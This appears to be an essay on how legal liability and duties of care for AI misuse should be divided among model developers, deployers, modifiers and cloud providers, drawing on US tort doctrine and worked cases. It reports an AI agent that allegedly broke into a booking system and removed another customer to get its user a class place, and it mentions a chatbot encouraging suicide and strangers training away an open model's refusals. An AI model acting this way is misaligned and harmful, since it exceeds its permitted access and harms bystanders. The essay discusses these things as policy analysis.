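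The most doubtful premise is that the developer should be held responsible for misuse by other people. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would make the developer pay merely for releasing a model that teaches well. US courts have similarly held that car dealers don't have to check whether buyers have driving licences.

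One could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw this line clearly, because there is no sharp boundary between the ability to find flaws in simple code and the ability to attack a power grid. He prefers negligence law, under which a developer is liable if it failed to take reasonable care. Releasing a more dangerous capability then requires more care and a stronger justification. The most defensible version of the argument seems to be that creating a capability gives a developer a duty of care, but does not make it liable for every harm users cause.

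### The component-parts rule

The standard wording of the component-parts doctrine is in section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential summary of American law. A seller whose component was not defective is liable only if the seller participated substantially in integrating it into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

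The Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) concerned a press that crushed a factory worker's hand. Komatsu made the presses for the production line, and another company, Orii, drew the line's layout to the factory owner's specifications. Each press had a light curtain, which stopped the line if anything broke its beam. But the layout placed an unloading robot in the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. A federal court ruled for Komatsu because its presses were safe when they left its factory. The Tennessee court confirmed that the state's law includes the component-parts rule. Without that rule, the maker of a sound part would have to examine products it had no role in developing.

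A developer resembles Komatsu if it sells every customer the same model, and less so if it customises the model. Under the official comments to section 5, a seller may participate substantially by designing a part specifically for the finished product, or by helping to choose the part that best suits that product. A developer that works with a chemistry company to decide what the company's assistant should answer would probably meet this test, but one that only fine-tunes a model to the company's specifications probably would not.

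Hosting the model is less likely to count, because the comments say that technical services or advice alone are not enough. But hosting weakens the reason for the rule, because the developer of a hosted model already processes every request, whereas Komatsu would have had to send engineers to inspect its customer's factory.

If courts treated monitoring as participation in the product's design, developers could reduce their liability by monitoring less. It would be better to give them a separate duty to monitor for serious misuse, whether or not they helped design the product.

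The rule is also uncertain in practice. Fischer (2002) found that cases about component suppliers often seemed confused and contradictory, even for physical goods. Fine-tuned models are even harder to separate into parts. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) proposes that courts consider several factors, including each party's expertise, what it could foresee, its part in causing the harm, and the stage at which precautions would be most efficient. This approach is sensible because it combines all three arguments, but it leaves a developer unsure of its position until a court has weighed the factors.

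The Florida case *Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether Google could be liable as the maker of a language model used as a component of another company's chatbot. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes from the court's early rulings that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. But those rulings were on a motion to dismiss, which only settles whether a claim may continue.

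Developers may argue that a model's answers are information and so fall outside EU product liability, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*. The EU judgment they would cite concerned a newspaper, and a court might instead compare a model to the traffic data in a car's navigation system, which is a component of the product.

### Four cases

In the simplest case, someone opens an account with a developer's chatbot and asks for help breaking into a company's network. Only the user knows the purpose for certain, but the developer can see the requests, refuse them, close the account and, if it has kept the logs, investigate later. Under the argument from knowledge, the developer would have to act only once the requests revealed the purpose. The other two arguments support a filter from the start, because one filter covers every user and the developer created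 the capability. The developer should therefore filter and monitor for serious misuse, and verify users before giving them restricted capabilities.

When a deployer builds a chemistry assistant on a model that the developer hosts, the two have different information about possible misuse. Suppose a customer that claims to make paint asks about a chemical that is useful for nerve agents but not for paint. The deployer knows what the customer claims to make and can suspend it without affecting other customers. The developer sees only the question. It can refuse to answer, but if the questions continue and it doesn't know which customer is asking, it may have to cut off the deployer and all its customers. The deployer should therefore check customers. The developer should run a basic filter against weapons chemistry for all its deployers, since it would be wasteful and risky for each to build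 its own, and should tell them what the filter misses.

In the third case, a laboratory publishes a model's weights, and a stranger trains away its refusals and uploads the result. The stranger knows the model has been altered but may not know who will eventually use it. A website can delete its copy, but nobody can recall the others. A company that offers the altered model as a hosted service can still control access to that service. Ansari notes that controls outside a model can persist after fine-tuning removes those inside it.

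The argument from knowledge gives the laboratory almost no duty here. But the laboratory was the last party able to prevent the alteration, so it should test before release what cheap fine-tuning can do, and keep the weights private if the result could be catastrophic. The modifier should test its own changes. Williams and colleagues suggest that someone with the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of a modification than someone who fine-tunes through a provider's service. A malicious modifier will ignore the duty to test, which is another reason for the laboratory to act first.

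The last case is a start-up that rents 20,000 chips for 60 days to train a model. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the run will use about 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The cloud provider knows who is paying and can stop the run, but it may not know what the model is for. Once the start-up moves the weights elsewhere, the provider has only billing and usage records.

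Checking a few very large customers takes little work, so the provider should verify who they are and who owns them. The argument from profit is too broad here, because it would also give duties to the chipmaker and the electricity company, which profit from the training run too. The start-up should test the new model because it is the developer.

| Case | Who knows the use | Who can stop it | Who can check later | Duty that follows |
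|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model used directly | User; developer in part, from the requests | Developer | Developer, if it keeps logs | Developer filters, monitors and verifies users of restricted capabilities |
| Chemistry assistant built on a hosted model | Customer; deployer in part | Deployer for one customer; developer for one request or the whole deployer | Both, with different evidence | Deployer checks customers; developer runs a basic filter and explains its limits |
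| Altered open-weight model | User; sometimes the modifier | Original developer before release; modifier before publishing its version; a host for its own service | Usually only investigators, after harm | Developer tests likely alterations before release; modifier tests its changes; host controls access |
| Computing power rented for training | Customer | Cloud provider during training | Cloud provider, from usage records only | Provider verifies large customers and keeps records; customer tests the model |

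### Where the export analogy fails

These duties apply whether or not anything crosses a border. Export law takes effect at the border because it protects one country from foreign armies and weapons programmes. An attack on a hospital does the same damage if the attacker lives in the same country, so a rule against AI misuse should cover domestic users too.

An exporter also decides on one order at a time, whereas a chatbot account may send thousands of requests over several years, so a check at sign-up is not enough. With millions of users, developers have to rely mainly on automatic filters and reserve human review for serious warnings and restricted capabilities.

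Suppliers also differ in how much control they keep. After a sale, a machine maker can do little except refuse spare parts and repairs, so it is fair to expect more from the developer of a hosted model. The publisher of open weights has even less control than the machine maker, because copies of the weights need no spare parts.

Finally, export licensing relies on officials being able to assess an item when they decide whether to license it. They can do this for a lathe, whose precision an engineer can measure before sale, but often not for a model, because people may discover what it can do only after its release. Suppose a researcher finds that a year-old model can break into bank networks when connected to new software tools. If the model is hosted, the developer can block the method for every user that day. If the weights are public, the developer can only warn people, and the warning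 may help attackers. Developers of hosted models should therefore keep testing after release, while developers of open-weight models need a wider safety margin beforehand.

### Harm without a malicious user

End-use rules prohibit certain purposes, but a model can do harm even when nobody has a prohibited purpose. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that an Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Checking the user's identity and purpose would have revealed nothing wrong.

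The argument from knowledge helps little here, because perhaps nobody knew what the agent would do. The argument from cost supports giving duties to both the developer, which can train agents not to break into systems, and the deployer, which can limit what an agent does without approval. The developer's contribution to the danger is also much clearer than in a case of misuse, because no third party chose the harmful act.

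Ramakrishnan proposes making some of these cases easier for victims to bring by treating a "behavioral malfunction" as enough evidence of carelessness for a jury to consider. This would cover conduct that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, and perhaps conduct that breaches a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that encourages a distressed user to commit suicide would qualify, while a medical chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis would not. The misdiagnosed patient would need other evidence that the developer had been careless.

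Breaking into a booking system might well qualify too. But Ramakrishnan notes that US tort law generally offers no remedy for unauthorised access that causes no tangible harm or loss of data, so courts would first have to recognise a new duty of care. The displaced gym member probably wouldn't sue anyway, and many such small harms would still go unpunished.

The original developer should not be liable for every accident. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient is misdiagnosed as a result, the university should be liable. The developer should be liable only if it had reason to think the university would be careless. This approach is close to the component-parts rule, and it encourages developers to share models with people who can use them well.

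### Rules for uses or duties upstream

Some people would place nearly all duties on the companies and people who use models. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that liability should arise only from products designed for particular needs, not from the underlying models. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, warns that liability for users' misuse could leave only the largest developers in business and lead them to restrict features and customers. This warning is plausible, as the medicine feature example shows, although the firm has an obvious interest in limiting liability.

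Wang and colleagues favour regulating how models are used, partly because specialist laws already cover many uses. This argument is persuasive for ordinary harms. A labour inspector can examine how a company uses a model to reject applicants, including how managers treat its recommendations, which a test of the model alone would not show.

The case for upstream duties is strongest when the harm would be catastrophic. Punishing the user of a biological weapon comes too late, and the user could never compensate the victims, nor might the developer be able to. If a developer with $20 billion in assets causes $200 billion in harm, it can lose only the $20 billion, so the threat of liability reflects a tenth of the damage. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer facing ruin may take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to avoid it. Liability can also discourage developers from investigating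 dangers, because what they find may help a future plaintiff. He concludes that officials or independent experts need the power to check developers' precautions before any harm occurs.

Other parties besides the developer are also worth regulating. Wang and colleagues suggest tracing the whole chain of steps that leads to a harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs biological materials, equipment and time for tests as well as an idea, so suppliers and laboratories can still stop them. AI could weaken these barriers by combining several steps into one, finding a route that uses ordinary materials, or making the work faster. Regulators should therefore identify which barriers an AI model weakens and strengthen those that remain.

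Upstream duties seem to matter most for harms such as cyberattacks, which need no laboratory or rare materials, so fewer people can stop them after the model has answered. But an upstream duty is less effective once other developers have published equally capable weights. It may then only delay attackers, although even a short delay can give defenders time to repair their systems.

Wang and colleagues accept rules for models themselves as a last resort, and Ramakrishnan rejects strict liability for every misuse, so their disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Both positions are compatible with upstream duties for a short list of catastrophic capabilities and with rules for particular uses elsewhere. The difficult part is deciding what belongs on the list. A credible test showing that the model gives substantial help with a difficult step would be a better standard than proof that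 the capability has caused harm. A developer might want such proof, but for a pandemic it would come too late.

### When each party relies on the other

If several parties have duties, each may assume that another will catch the problem. Suppose that a developer's filter and a deployer's customer checks each stop 90% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, only 1% of those requests get through. But if each company does less because it relies on the other, and each stops only 50%, then 25% get through, compared with 10% for a single careful company.

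Liability law partly deals with this after an injury. As Wang and colleagues explain, a victim can hold every company in a product's chain of sale liable, and the companies then settle among themselves who pays. The victim doesn't have to find the right defendant, but AI makes the settlement harder. The legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila examines this "problem of many hands" in a report for Mozilla (2025). The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes her explaining that AI systems are opaque and complex, which makes it hard to identify which mistakes led to an accident.

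The law or companies' contracts should specify, before an accident, who performs each check and who must act when a check fails. A general instruction to take care is not enough. In the Tennessee factory, one company supplied the light curtain, another drew a layout that made it unusable, and a third ran the line without it. Broad definitions make duties harder to assign. In a model law on AI liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses, operates, integrates or makes available a frontier model, even for personal use. This would be a poor basis for assigning precautions, because a private user can't take all the precautions a hospital can.

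For the chemistry assistant, the developer could attach an anonymous customer number to each warning from its filter. The deployer would have to identify the customer, investigate and reply within two days. If it didn't reply, the developer would block that customer's requests. Neither company could assume the other had dealt with the warning, and the developer would need the customer's name only if the case became serious.

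For the most dangerous requests, each company should design its check as if the other's did not exist. Honest chemists would sometimes have to pass two checks, but preventing a mass poisoning justifies that burden. For minor harms, the burden of a second check may outweigh its benefit, and making one company responsible is enough.
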